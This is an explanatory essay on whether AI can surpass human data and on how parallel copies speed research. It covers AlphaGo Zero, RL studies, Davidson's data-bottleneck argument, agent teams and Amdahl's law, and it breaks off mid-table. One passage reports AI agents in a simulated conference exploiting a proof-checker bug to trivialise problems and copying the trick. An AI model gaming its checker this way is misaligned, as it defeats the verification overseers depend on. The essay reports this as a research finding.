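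In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles at the board game Go. Quanta Magazine (2017) reported that early versions of AlphaGo first learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then improved by playing against themselves. This self-play took the program beyond the level of the amateurs it had imitated. Developers train today's language models in a similar order.

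A year later, DeepMind removed the human games altogether. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, given only the rules. For any position, its neural network estimated the probability of each move and predicted who would win. Before each move, a search program used the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which took about 0.4 seconds. The search usually found better moves than the network did alone, so DeepMind trained the network to match the search's choices. The next search then used the improved network.

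The team trained the network to reduce this error:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The formula uses no data from human games. In it, z is the actual result (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast of that result, π is the search's move probabilities, and p is the network's own move probabilities. The last term discourages large parameters, θ.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it within 24 hours. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, which had trained for several months. After three days and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0.

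A larger AlphaGo Zero network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games and reached a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, a similar program that used human games and board features chosen by people, was rated 4,858 and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games, about what the difference in ratings predicts. During training, it rediscovered standard human sequences for the corners of the board, and later tended to play variations that had been unknown.

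The result contradicts the idea that a model needs human examples to reach or exceed human skill. It also shows that parallel copies can help, because all of their games improved a single network. Playing 4.9 million games in three days means about 19 games a second. At 0.4 seconds a move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, so about 1,500 games had to be running at once.

AlphaGo Zero needed far more practice than a person does, though. Someone who played five games a day for 60 years would play about 110,000, so the three-day run amounted to 45 lifetimes of Go. The program could practice that much because Go has exact rules and a computer can determine the winner with very little computation. Without the search, the 40-day network was much weaker, with a rating of 3,055. Some of the program's advantage over people therefore came from computation during the game rather than from what it had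 learned.

### Mathematics and code since 2025

Mathematics and programming share some of Go's advantages. A program called Lean can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, and automated tests can show whether software works.

*Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) compares imitation and RL on the same programming problems. The teachers were three AI models, Claude, Codex and Grok, and the student was a smaller model that could already write code. On a difficult set of competition problems, the student solved 5.9% before training and 2.9% after learning to imitate the teachers' solutions. RL with automatically checked answers raised the score to 7.4%, and a longer run peaked at 8.8% before falling back to 7.4%.

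Those percentages match 4, 2, 5 and 6 problems out of 68. If the test was that small, the final gain from RL was one problem. The evidence that imitation did harm is more convincing, because the harm also appeared on an easier set of problems, with student models of two sizes. But it can't be evidence that the teachers' ability limited the student's, since the teachers were stronger. Copying the teachers' solutions apparently disrupted skills the student already had.

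Frontier systems have achieved much more. *From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, lists several achievements from 2025 and 2026, including faster methods of multiplying matrices and a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in a finite time. AI systems also produced a proof, checked in Lean, of a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Some other items on the list are less settled, such as "candidate refutations" of a well-known hypothesis about how long certain problems take to solve.

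Nobody knew the answers, so they could not have been in the training data. It is therefore no longer believable that existing human answers set a limit on what models can do in these fields. The results are weaker evidence of what a single copy of a model can do, since the report describes such work as possible today only at steep cost. A system that makes a vast number of attempts may find a proof that the same model would almost never find in one attempt. New proofs can also come from combining known techniques in ways nobody had tried.

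### Whether RL adds ability or draws it out

If RL only makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce, the human data from pre-training might still set the limit. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL raised its success rate on a single attempt to 80%, that would be a huge practical improvement, but the model before RL could already have found the answer with enough attempts.

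Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models trained with RL to the original models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models solved more of the problems with many attempts. RL had made good answers more likely and narrowed the range of solutions the models tried.

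Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Both results can be right, because a short training run may mostly sharpen existing skills while a longer one builds new skills on top of them.

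The distinction is also less sharp than it sounds. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, which would eventually produce a brilliant game given enough attempts, but the untrained network did not already know how to play Go. If RL raises a model's chance of success from one in a trillion to one in two, it has added ability in every sense that matters to a user. For today's language models, the more important question is how low the initial chance can be before RL finds no successes to learn from. Training on human data helps by making that initial chance much higher than it would be with random guessing.

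### The abstraction barrier

RL can take a model beyond human skill at a game with known rules, but scientists sometimes have to invent the concepts they need to describe a problem. *From AGI to ASI* uses the term "abstraction barrier" for the possibility that a model could remember more human concepts than any person and recombine them faster, yet be unable to form fundamentally new ones. People worked out concepts such as force and causality over centuries of observation and experiment, while current models get them ready-made from text.

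The report describes a thought experiment in which a modern model is trained on the usual amount of text, but with no science from Newton onward. In the report's view, such a model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity. The report suggests that rapid progress on tests shows mastery of what humans already know, so progress might slow when models have to go beyond it.

That comparison sets a very high bar. No person alive before Newton could have reached general relativity either, because it took generations of scientists, new mathematics and new observations. A fairer test of one model would be whether it could take the next step, from Brahe's measurements to Kepler's ellipses or from Kepler to Newton. The Brahe example suggests that old records can contain the necessary pattern, but the failures on orbital paths suggest that models trained with current methods may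 still fail to find it.

Alexander Lerchner, who formulated the hypothesis, also argues on more philosophical grounds that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because an experiencing agent has to connect physical reality with symbols. AlphaGo Zero is a difficult case for this view because it developed an understanding of influence, territory and the life and death of groups of stones without human examples. Lerchner could reply that people had already turned Go into symbols by writing its rules and scoring. But then the barrier would be turning the real world into a well-defined task, which people might overcome with better sensors and experiments.

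A more practical argument is that learning something nobody knows requires trying things outside the existing record and having a reliable way to tell which of them worked. The rules of Go determine which attempts worked, but biology and engineering require experiments. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that these experiments will slow models down even if they propose new laws of nature at digital speed.

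This argument is right about discoveries that need new measurements, but it doesn't show how much models could learn before needing them. Existing data probably contain many patterns that nobody has noticed, since no scientist can compare every result in every field. Simulations can also answer some questions where the physics is well understood. Models would then reach this limit later in mathematics and software than in medicine.

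Scoring can also go wrong in mathematics. *From AGI to ASI* describes a simulated conference where AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one, and others copied the trick. A model trained on such attempts would get better at exploiting the checker rather than at mathematics. These faults would be harder to catch once people could no longer judge the answers themselves.

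Even if the abstraction barrier is real, it would mainly limit individual models. According to the report, many copies near human level might still achieve far more together than one could alone, which is close to what the human-pace argument implies.

### Davidson's analysis of data shortages

In a September 2026 Forethought article on data bottlenecks, senior research fellow Tom Davidson set out to find the shortages most likely to prevent an intelligence explosion. He distinguishes three things a developer can lack. Quantity means more of the kind of data it already has, such as more programming problems of the same difficulty. Quality means better demonstrations of the same skills. Coverage means data on skills that are missing altogether, such as how to operate machines in a factory.

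He then considers three periods: the time before AI matches people at AI research, a "software intelligence explosion", and the later spread of AI into other work. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves its own methods very quickly while the number of chips stays roughly the same.

Davidson thinks data shortages could significantly delay the start. Developers have plenty of code, but few records of good research taste, the ability to tell which experiments are worth running. RL on one kind of task still transfers poorly to others. Developers might therefore have to build practice tasks for most of what an AI researcher does, or record researchers' screens as they work.

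Once the explosion has started, he doesn't expect the quantity of data to be much of a problem, because better software reduces the need for it. With a fixed number of chips, developers couldn't train on vastly more data anyway. They could learn more from each attempt at a task by scoring its intermediate steps, but he expects that to be a one-time gain.

Data quality worries him more, because once the data is as good as humans can make it, developers can't improve it by hiring better experts. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training, but an AI that has surpassed the bankers has nothing more to gain from their work.

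One way to get past the ceiling is to let a model think for a long time about a problem, then train it to give the improved answer quickly. AlphaGo Zero did this with its search. Another way is to have experts set problems that they can't solve but whose answers they can check. Davidson points out that developers already produce some data above the ceiling in this way. He expects it to take more work and computation than collecting good examples from people, so progress would slow when AI passed the ceiling.

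He attributes the shortage of coverage to what he calls the "paradigm tax". He expects AI to first match people at AI research through speed, numbers and wide knowledge, while still needing far more examples than a person to learn something new. If it then invented a replacement for the Transformer, it would have no human tutorials or code to learn the new design from. It might also invent programming languages and ways of organising research that made its old practice tasks less useful. AI could then be worse than people at using the techniques it had created, even while matching them on the ones it inherited.

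AI companies could help models learn a new technique by generating many examples of it in use, or by finding training methods that need fewer examples. They could also avoid techniques that were too expensive to learn, but would then miss some promising ideas. Both approaches would slow progress. People also have to learn each new technique from scratch, though, and AI would have some advantages over them. Thousands of copies could practise the technique in parallel, and a model could read everything written about it.

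Davidson expects the explosion to end with AI that learns from real-world data at least as efficiently as a person. His main reason is that learning methods transfer between fields better than trained models do. The same learning method can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The Transformer architecture, designed for text, also works for images and sound. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, notes that this efficiency will probably require new paradigms, which Davidson expects to arrive quickly. He is less sure that training a model from scratch will ever be as efficient as human learning. Models might instead learn while they work, or generate useful practice from a few real examples.

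Companies might still refuse to share their data. Davidson illustrates this with three imaginary firms that each earn $1 a year supplying bread, butter or cheese. If all three sold their data to an AI company, their industry would earn $9. If only two sold, it would earn $5, but the third firm could demand $4 of that because its data were scarce. Each firm would therefore be tempted to hold out. He thinks exclusive agreements, in which a firm's data train a model that only that firm can use, would often solve the problem. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion. That seems optimistic for jobs whose results take years to appear.

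### Does the handicap stay the same?

Davidson would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion, though he doesn't base this on a calculation. He argues that progress would still accelerate. Once AI passes the human-quality ceiling, people can't give it better data at any later stage. Losing that source makes every step harder, but Davidson sees no reason for it to make the difficulty grow faster from one step to the next. He applies the same reasoning to the paradigm tax, since every new paradigm starts without a human literature.

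The argument is easier to check with a formula. Suppose that without a data shortage, each step would take ρ times as long as the one before, and that the shortage multiplies the length of step n by hₙ. Then:

time for step n+1 ÷ time for step n = ρ × hₙ₊₁/hₙ

If h stays the same, it cancels out, and progress accelerates exactly as it would have without the shortage. But h doesn't have to stay the same for Davidson's conclusion to hold. Progress still accelerates if h grows by less than a factor of 1/ρ at each step. His own made-up example has steps of four months and one month, so ρ is a quarter. Adding a third step at the same rate gives:

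| Effect of the data shortage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 1 month | 0.25 months | 5.25 months |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 6 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 7.9 |
| Handicap starts at 1.5 and doubles each step | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Handicap starts at 1.5 and quadruples each step | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

If the handicap doubles at each step, progress still accelerates, but these three steps take twice as long as they would have without a shortage. If it quadruples at each step, progress stops accelerating. The conclusion is therefore fairly safe if progress would otherwise speed up as sharply as in the example. But if each step would otherwise have taken 80% as long as the last, a handicap that grew by more than 25% per step would make progress slow down.

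The handicap might grow for several reasons. The first technique that AI invents may resemble existing ones, so much of what people have written would still help, but that might no longer be true by the third or fourth. Checking could also become harder as problems moved further beyond human understanding, and some improvements might need slower experiments. Losing human help would be equally bad at each step, but replacing it could take more resources each time.

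A better learning method would also reduce the paradigm tax for every later technique, and Davidson thinks the tax would disappear once AI could learn new ideas as efficiently as people. Forethought's notes to the article describe a case in which passing the human-quality ceiling helps. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, existing trends already include some slowing each year. That slowing would end once AI was past the ceiling, and progress could accelerate more than the trends suggest. Davidson finds this less likely because getting data from people and making better data from scratch seem to him like different kinds of work.

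One reader of the article raised the more basic problem that judging research at a moving frontier may require developing good taste from a few examples. If so, an AI without human-level sample efficiency might not accelerate at all, however many more examples it generated. Treating the handicap as constant assumes that every step is possible with enough effort, but extra effort would not easily make up for lacking this ability.

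Davidson expects people to keep doing the parts of AI research that have little data for as long as they are better at them than AI. He thinks AI could get by without people through constant checking, testing and long periods of thought, though this would slow its work a lot. He expects AI's advantages elsewhere, including the number of copies that could run, to make up for the slowdown.

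## Experiments on many copies working at once

Researchers can test how much parallel copies help by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing only how many copies work on a task. The copies can work separately, with a person or program choosing the best result, or divide the task and send each other messages.

### Independent attempts

The simplest arrangement gives the same problem to k copies. Their answers differ because the software that runs a model picks each token partly at random. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same formula that Rozanov and colleagues used for repeated checks. If p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 1,000 make it almost certain, so in theory enough copies of a poor model can match an excellent one.

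Real gains are usually smaller. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that attempts by the same model are correlated, and a thousand attempts that all make the same mistake are no more useful than one. The gain also depends on how success rates vary between problems, which an average doesn't show. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts on a set of 100 problems. If it has a 1% chance on each problem, it will solve about 63 of them with 100 attempts at each. If it always solves one problem and never solves the other 99, it will still solve only one.

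Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. One of their tests, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real faults in software projects. An open DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one. The gain is large, but it took far more attempts than the formula suggests. If the model had had a 15.9% chance of fixing each fault on every attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58% of them, but they fixed 29.6%.

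Very weak models sometimes had the largest proportional gains. Google's small Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competition programming problems with one attempt per problem and 7.1% with 10,000. But the eight models in the older Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters, solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts. A model that fails a problem 10,000 times in a row probably has less than a 0.03% chance of solving it per attempt. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training, and no practical number of copies made up for that.

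A shorter run of failures is much weaker evidence that a model can't solve a problem. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) retested a model on problems it had failed 128 times out of 128. With another 128 attempts at each, the model solved about 19.5% of them. So a problem that looks impossible after a hundred attempts may only be very hard, and enough copies will sometimes solve it.

Several attempts by a weaker model can also be cheaper than one attempt by a better model. In 2024, five attempts per problem with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 for all of SWE-bench Lite. One attempt per problem with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed slightly fewer of the faults (26.7%). The better choice depended on the task. With equal computation, many attempts by a small Llama model solved more maths problems than fewer attempts by a large one, but the large model was nearly always better for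 competition programming.

More recent results suggest that RL training increases the share of problems that a large number of copies can solve. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a 36-billion-parameter ByteDance model on competition programming, then tested it on 456 hard problems. Before RL, the model solved about 20% with one attempt and just under 60% with 256. After RL, it solved 38% with one attempt and 73% with 256. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest the results differ because programming offers a wider range of possible solutions for RL to discover.

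### Recognising the right answer

All these scores count a problem as solved if any attempt is right. That is fair when a program can test every answer, as with software tests or Lean proofs. Otherwise, the system still has to pick the right answer from among the wrong ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as the share of problems with a right answer among the attempts, minus the share for which the system selects one.

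Repeated attempts can produce far more right answers than automatic methods can pick out. Brown and colleagues gave a small Llama model a set of maths word problems. With 100 attempts, at least one was right for 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 this rose to 98.44%. They then selected answers automatically, either by taking the most common one or by using a second model to score them. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%, because the new right answers were rare and neither method could find them.

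Models have become better at checking since then, but the gap remains. When Zhang and colleagues' model made eight attempts at each problem, at least one attempt was right for about 54% of the problems. When the model then judged its own solutions to choose one, it chose correctly for 43% of the problems with one verdict per solution and 48% with eight. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is limited more by how well it checks than by how many checks it makes.

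Even a good automatic check becomes less trustworthy as attempts multiply. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the share of passing answers that are actually wrong:

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

If the check passes a wrong answer with probability ε = 1% and the model's true success rate α is 20%, only about 4% of the answers that pass are wrong. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts (α = 0.1%), 91% are wrong. Large numbers of copies are most useful on problems that a model hardly ever solves, where a small flaw in the check also does the most damage.

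In the main experiment of *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), on software bugs like those in SWE-bench Lite, most of the remaining failures were problems that no attempt had solved, so even perfect checking could not have fixed them.

### Many short attempts or one long one

A developer could instead use the same number of tokens to run one copy for longer. Each reasoning step can then build on earlier ones, while separate copies may all do the same work.

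Several comparisons favour a single long attempt. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) tested five open models on three sets of reasoning problems. With the same number of tokens, the models either made separate attempts and took a vote or refined their earlier attempts. Refining did better in 95.6% of the combinations tested. *L1* (2025) also found that voting was almost always worse than longer reasoning for the same number of tokens, although voting improved some models' scores by more than 10%. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), where models had to carry out long series of simple steps, voting helped slightly, but much less than letting the model reason before each answer.

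Other studies, however, favor parallel attempts. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports about 22% higher accuracy from parallel attempts than from making a model continue when it would otherwise have stopped. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) found that, for the same number of tokens, separate attempts were much better than revisions at producing at least one right answer.

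In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason. They compared eight separate solutions with a chain of eight in which the model saw its earlier work, and the separate solutions did better in both mathematics and programming. Seeing an earlier answer made the models stop exploring. They thought much less before each revision, sometimes for under 2,000 tokens, and often repeated their previous solution almost word for word. One model gave 147 as the answer to a maths problem twice in a row, with the same faulty argument, when the right answer was 735. The extra text to read wasn't the main problem, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before a question made no clear difference.

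These results conflict less than they seem to. Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions, but the chain of revisions used fewer thinking tokens and therefore less computation. The 16,000-token study prolonged the reasoning artificially. Just telling a model to keep going or try again is a poor way to use a long attempt, especially if the model gets no new information about what went wrong.

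Zhang and colleagues trained their model to check its own solutions and to use the criticism when revising them. With that training, revising did better than separate attempts at every number of tokens they tested:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Separate attempts | 160,000 | 45% |
| One copy that checks and revises | 160,000 | 49% |
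| The same, with more rounds | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 copies that each check and revise | 7.6 million | 61% |

The single copy stopped improving at about 55%. Adding 15 more copies helped because they tried different approaches, but the last six points took 15 times as many tokens. A perfect judge choosing among 16 single attempts could have reached about the same final score with only about a million tokens. Much of the extra computation therefore compensated for imperfect checking.

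Tokens are also only a rough measure of computation. Most language models draw on all the earlier tokens to produce each new one, so a token late in a long attempt takes more computation than one in a short attempt. When the ByteDance model's attempts averaged 100,000 tokens, a single RL update took about four hours on 256 processors. Separate, shorter attempts avoid much of this extra computation and can all run at the same time. For a developer with plenty of hardware and a deadline, these advantages may matter more than using tokens efficiently.

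### Teams of agents

Copies can divide up work instead of repeating it. Here, an agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a web browser and reacting to what happens. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with teams on six sets of tasks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tested 260 combinations of model, task set and form of organisation.

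There were four kinds of team. In the first, the agents worked alone and a program combined their results. In the second, one agent handed out the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a leader with some direct discussion. All the agents had the same instructions and tools, and each team shared roughly the number of steps that a single agent would get.

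| Kind of task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Working at a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results ranged from an 81% gain to a 70% loss.

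The financial tasks were easy to split. One agent could study news and regulation, another the company's official filings and a third its operations, and the leader then combined their findings. A single agent had to study these in turn and covered each less thoroughly. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stones and made the wall. A team might give the recipe to one agent, the list of available materials to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing. The agents then used much of their budget telling each other things that any of them could have looked up.

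The agents that worked separately did worst on five of the six sets of tasks. This is consistent with the gains from repeated attempts, because the program that combined their results didn't compare them or take a vote. Teams whose members checked each other's work made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents, while the agents that worked separately made 4.6% more than single agents.

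Kim and colleagues also suggest that a team stops being worthwhile once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The idea makes sense, since a good agent leaves little room for improvement and agents in a team still spend effort messaging each other. But the exact figure is uncertain because the study used only six sets of tasks, and the office tasks break the rule slightly. The statistical link behind the figure also became unreliable once the researchers allowed for results on the same set of tasks being related. Two of the sets used only 20 tasks for each combination, so their scores each have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

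Most of the teams had three or four members. In a side experiment with teams of up to nine, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. When one agent led the team, the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less from each agent added beyond five. Since copies of one model share its blind spots, the researchers also tried 13 teams that mixed models. Mixed teams with a leader scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only the stronger model. Mixed teams of equals scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

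Communication takes up a growing share of the work as teams get larger. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a debating team 26 and a team with both a leader and discussion 44. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the number of turns for a team of n agents:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

It predicts that a team of ten would need about 157 turns, nearly 22 times as many as one agent. That figure is already an extrapolation. Nobody would organise a thousand copies so that each had to talk to all the others, which human organisations avoid by dividing into departments.

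The paper also reports that single agents achieved 2.8 to 5 times as many successes per token as the teams that communicated. That is hard to reconcile with its other results, since it says all the systems used the same number of reasoning tokens and their overall success rates were nearly equal. The ratios may count tokens from messages that the matched budget left out. Kim and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report of agents using 15 times as many tokens, but that figure compares multi-agent systems with ordinary chats.

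These experiments test whether a fixed amount of thinking is better split among several agents or given to one, whereas forecasts about millions of copies assume that the total amount grows. With more total thinking, a team can be inefficient and still get more done than any single agent. The planning results are nevertheless a warning, because teams did much worse on those tasks than one agent would have done by ignoring the others. A sensible organisation would give such a task to one copy and assign the rest to other work. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question whether very large groups would learn to organise themselves this way.

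### Work that cannot be divided

The computer designer Gene Amdahl described the basic limit on parallel work in 1967. If a fraction s of a job is serial and n workers share the rest perfectly, then:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

| Serial share of the job | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Unlimited copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
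| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times | 2 times |

By Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, 1,000 copies finish it less than ten times as fast as one copy, and the last 900 add very little speed. The law applies to the speed of a single job, so it doesn't limit the total amount of work. The same 1,000 copies could do 1,000 separate jobs in the time one copy takes to do one. This fits the human-pace argument quite well, because the total can keep growing with the number of copies while a single long project hardly speeds up.

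The size of a job's serial part may depend on how cleverly people organise the work, but computer scientists believe that for some problems no way of organising the work would make it small. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to machine learning and compares two kinds of Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a player can fill in many squares without knowing the others, so several players could share the work. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so extra players would mostly have to wait. A set of easy puzzles might take the same total effort as one hard puzzle, but more players would speed up only the easy set.

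Their formal definition uses circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations arranged in layers. All the operations in a layer can happen at once, but each layer needs the results of the one before. The width of a circuit therefore represents parallel work and its depth represents serial time. A problem counts as parallel if a circuit can solve every case of size N with:

- a width that grows no faster than some fixed power of N, and
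- a depth that grows no faster than some fixed power of log N.

Any other problem is "inherently serial". If the problem size N is a million, log N (to base 2) is about 20, so a circuit whose depth grows as the square of log N needs around 400 layers, while following a process one step at a time might take a million steps.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples is Rule 110, a row of cells, each on or off. At every step, eight rules determine each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Mathematicians have proved that this system can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut to the row's state a million steps later would also be a shortcut for every other step-by-step calculation. Another example is bodies that move and collide, because an arrangement of billiard balls can also act as a computer. They also include sequential decision-making, where each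 choice affects the next, and answering mathematical questions.

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) uses a puzzle to show why many short attempts may not replace one long one. The puzzle has two separate chains of linked points, with the points' names shuffled. A model gets the starting point of one chain and has to say which of two end points belongs to it. If each chain has 100 links, a model that looks up one point at a time can find the answer in 99 steps by following the chain. In the paper's simplified account of how models reason, a model limited to 49 steps has exactly a 50% chance of being right, and so does a vote among a million such models.

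For a second kind of puzzle, with junctions where a model can take a wrong turn, they prove that the number of short attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of junctions. This proof also relies on the simplified account, but they found a similar pattern in real models. In some cases, even a slightly shorter limit on each attempt required many more attempts to compensate.

The theory has limits, several of which Liu and colleagues point out. It depends on the assumption that some problems solvable in a reasonable number of steps are inherently serial, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. It also concerns worst cases, so a problem can be serial in general even if a parallel method handles most cases that come up in practice, and an approximate answer may be good enough. Linear programming, which companies use to plan production and deliveries, belongs to a class of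 problems that experts think are inherently serial, but fast approximate methods usually work well. For problems so hard that the number of steps becomes unmanageable, the total amount of computation is a bigger obstacle than the need to do the steps in order.

The hypothesis also leaves serial problems within AI's reach. A language model does only a limited number of serial steps to produce one token, but it can do many more by writing out a long chain of reasoning. People have to work through such problems step by step too, so whether AI solves them faster than people depends on how fast each can take the steps, and adding copies doesn't change that.

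### More copies or faster copies

Large language models often write about 100 tokens a second. If a person's thinking amounts to roughly one token a second for eight hours a day, a model running around the clock at that speed produces about 300 times as many tokens. The figure for people is a guess, and the comparison assumes that a token of a model's reasoning is as useful as a token of a person's.

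A model's speed often doesn't let it finish a task sooner than a person. On the software task in Ord's example, o3 would need about 185 times as many tokens as a person thinking at the assumed rate, so it would finish later. Newer models need fewer tokens. If the number fell as sharply on this task as in Epoch AI's comparison of maths results, the model would finish in about 19 minutes, compared with an hour and a half for the person.

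Developers can make each copy faster, but the same hardware can then run fewer copies. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 70 billion bytes and the chip can read 3.5 trillion bytes a second, it can read them all 50 times a second, which limits each copy to 50 tokens a second. But every copy uses the same weights, so the chip can calculate the next token for dozens of copies during each reading. Developers can therefore run many slow copies on few chips.

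To go faster, the developer can split the weights among eight chips, so that each reads only an eighth of them. In principle, this allows 400 tokens a second, but communication between the chips reduces the gain, which was only 3.75-fold in Min's simulation of training. With that gain, the developer would have an eighth as many copies and less than half the total output. Liu and colleagues argue that future progress will depend partly on hardware built for speed, such as very large chips that keep the weights close to the circuits that use them.

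In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the writer Gwern Branwen examined what speed alone could achieve. He used a room from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z* in which people live through a year while one day passes outside, making them 365 times as fast. Gwern found surprisingly few good uses for it. Researchers inside couldn't order a missing part, email a colleague or run a trial on patients. They might follow a bad idea for months because nobody outside could tell them it was wrong. If Google sent its programmers in for a year, they would come out the next day with a vast number of changes to their software, which people would still have to review, test in the real world and deliver to customers.

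He also compared the chamber with running ordinary computers in parallel. A company with a year's worth of calculations could put one computer in the chamber or run 365 cheap ones outside for a day. The cheap ones would usually be the better choice, unless the calculations had to be done one after another.

Gwern then argued that a human mind running on a computer would escape most of these problems, and much of his reasoning also applies to language models. A fast copy can stay connected to the internet. At 365 times human speed, a web page that takes a second to load would feel like a wait of more than six minutes, but the copy could switch to another task or slow down while it waited. It also uses the outside world's power stations and chip factories instead of bringing its own supplies, and it doesn't grow old while it studies. He thinks sceptics who expect faster minds to make little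 difference are picturing someone shut in the chamber.

Adding copies does not make a slow experiment finish sooner. Suppose a research project takes one copy 100 days: 60 days of thinking that several copies could split, 20 days of thinking that has to happen in order, and 20 days of waiting for experiments.

| Copies | Speed of each copy | Length of the project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 100 days |
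| 1,000 | normal | 40 days |
| 1 | 10 times normal | 28 days |
| 1,000 | 10 times normal | 22 days |

A single copy running at ten times normal speed finishes the project sooner than a thousand copies at normal speed, because the extra speed also shortens the serial thinking. With a thousand copies at ten times normal speed, the project takes 22 days, 20 of them spent waiting for experiments. To shorten it much further, the copies would have to find faster experiments or a way to run fewer of them.

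## What the economics of research says about adding researchers

Unless developers learn to merge what copies learn from long and varied experience, copies can make AI more capable only by doing research that improves the next model. How much they help then depends on how much adding researchers speeds up research. Economists have studied this question for decades in fields from agriculture to computer chips, though with human researchers.

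### The research equation

Most forecasts of automated AI research start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^φ

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. In AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the computation needed to train an equally capable model. L is the amount of research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that makes the units fit.

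The parallelization exponent, λ, describes how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles, usually because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes".

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. Better tools make φ larger, while using up the easy ideas makes it smaller. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

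growth rate = δ·L^λ/A^β, where β = 1 − φ

If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth as technology advances. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

With everything else unchanged, multiplying the researchers by n multiplies the speed of progress by n^λ:

| λ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
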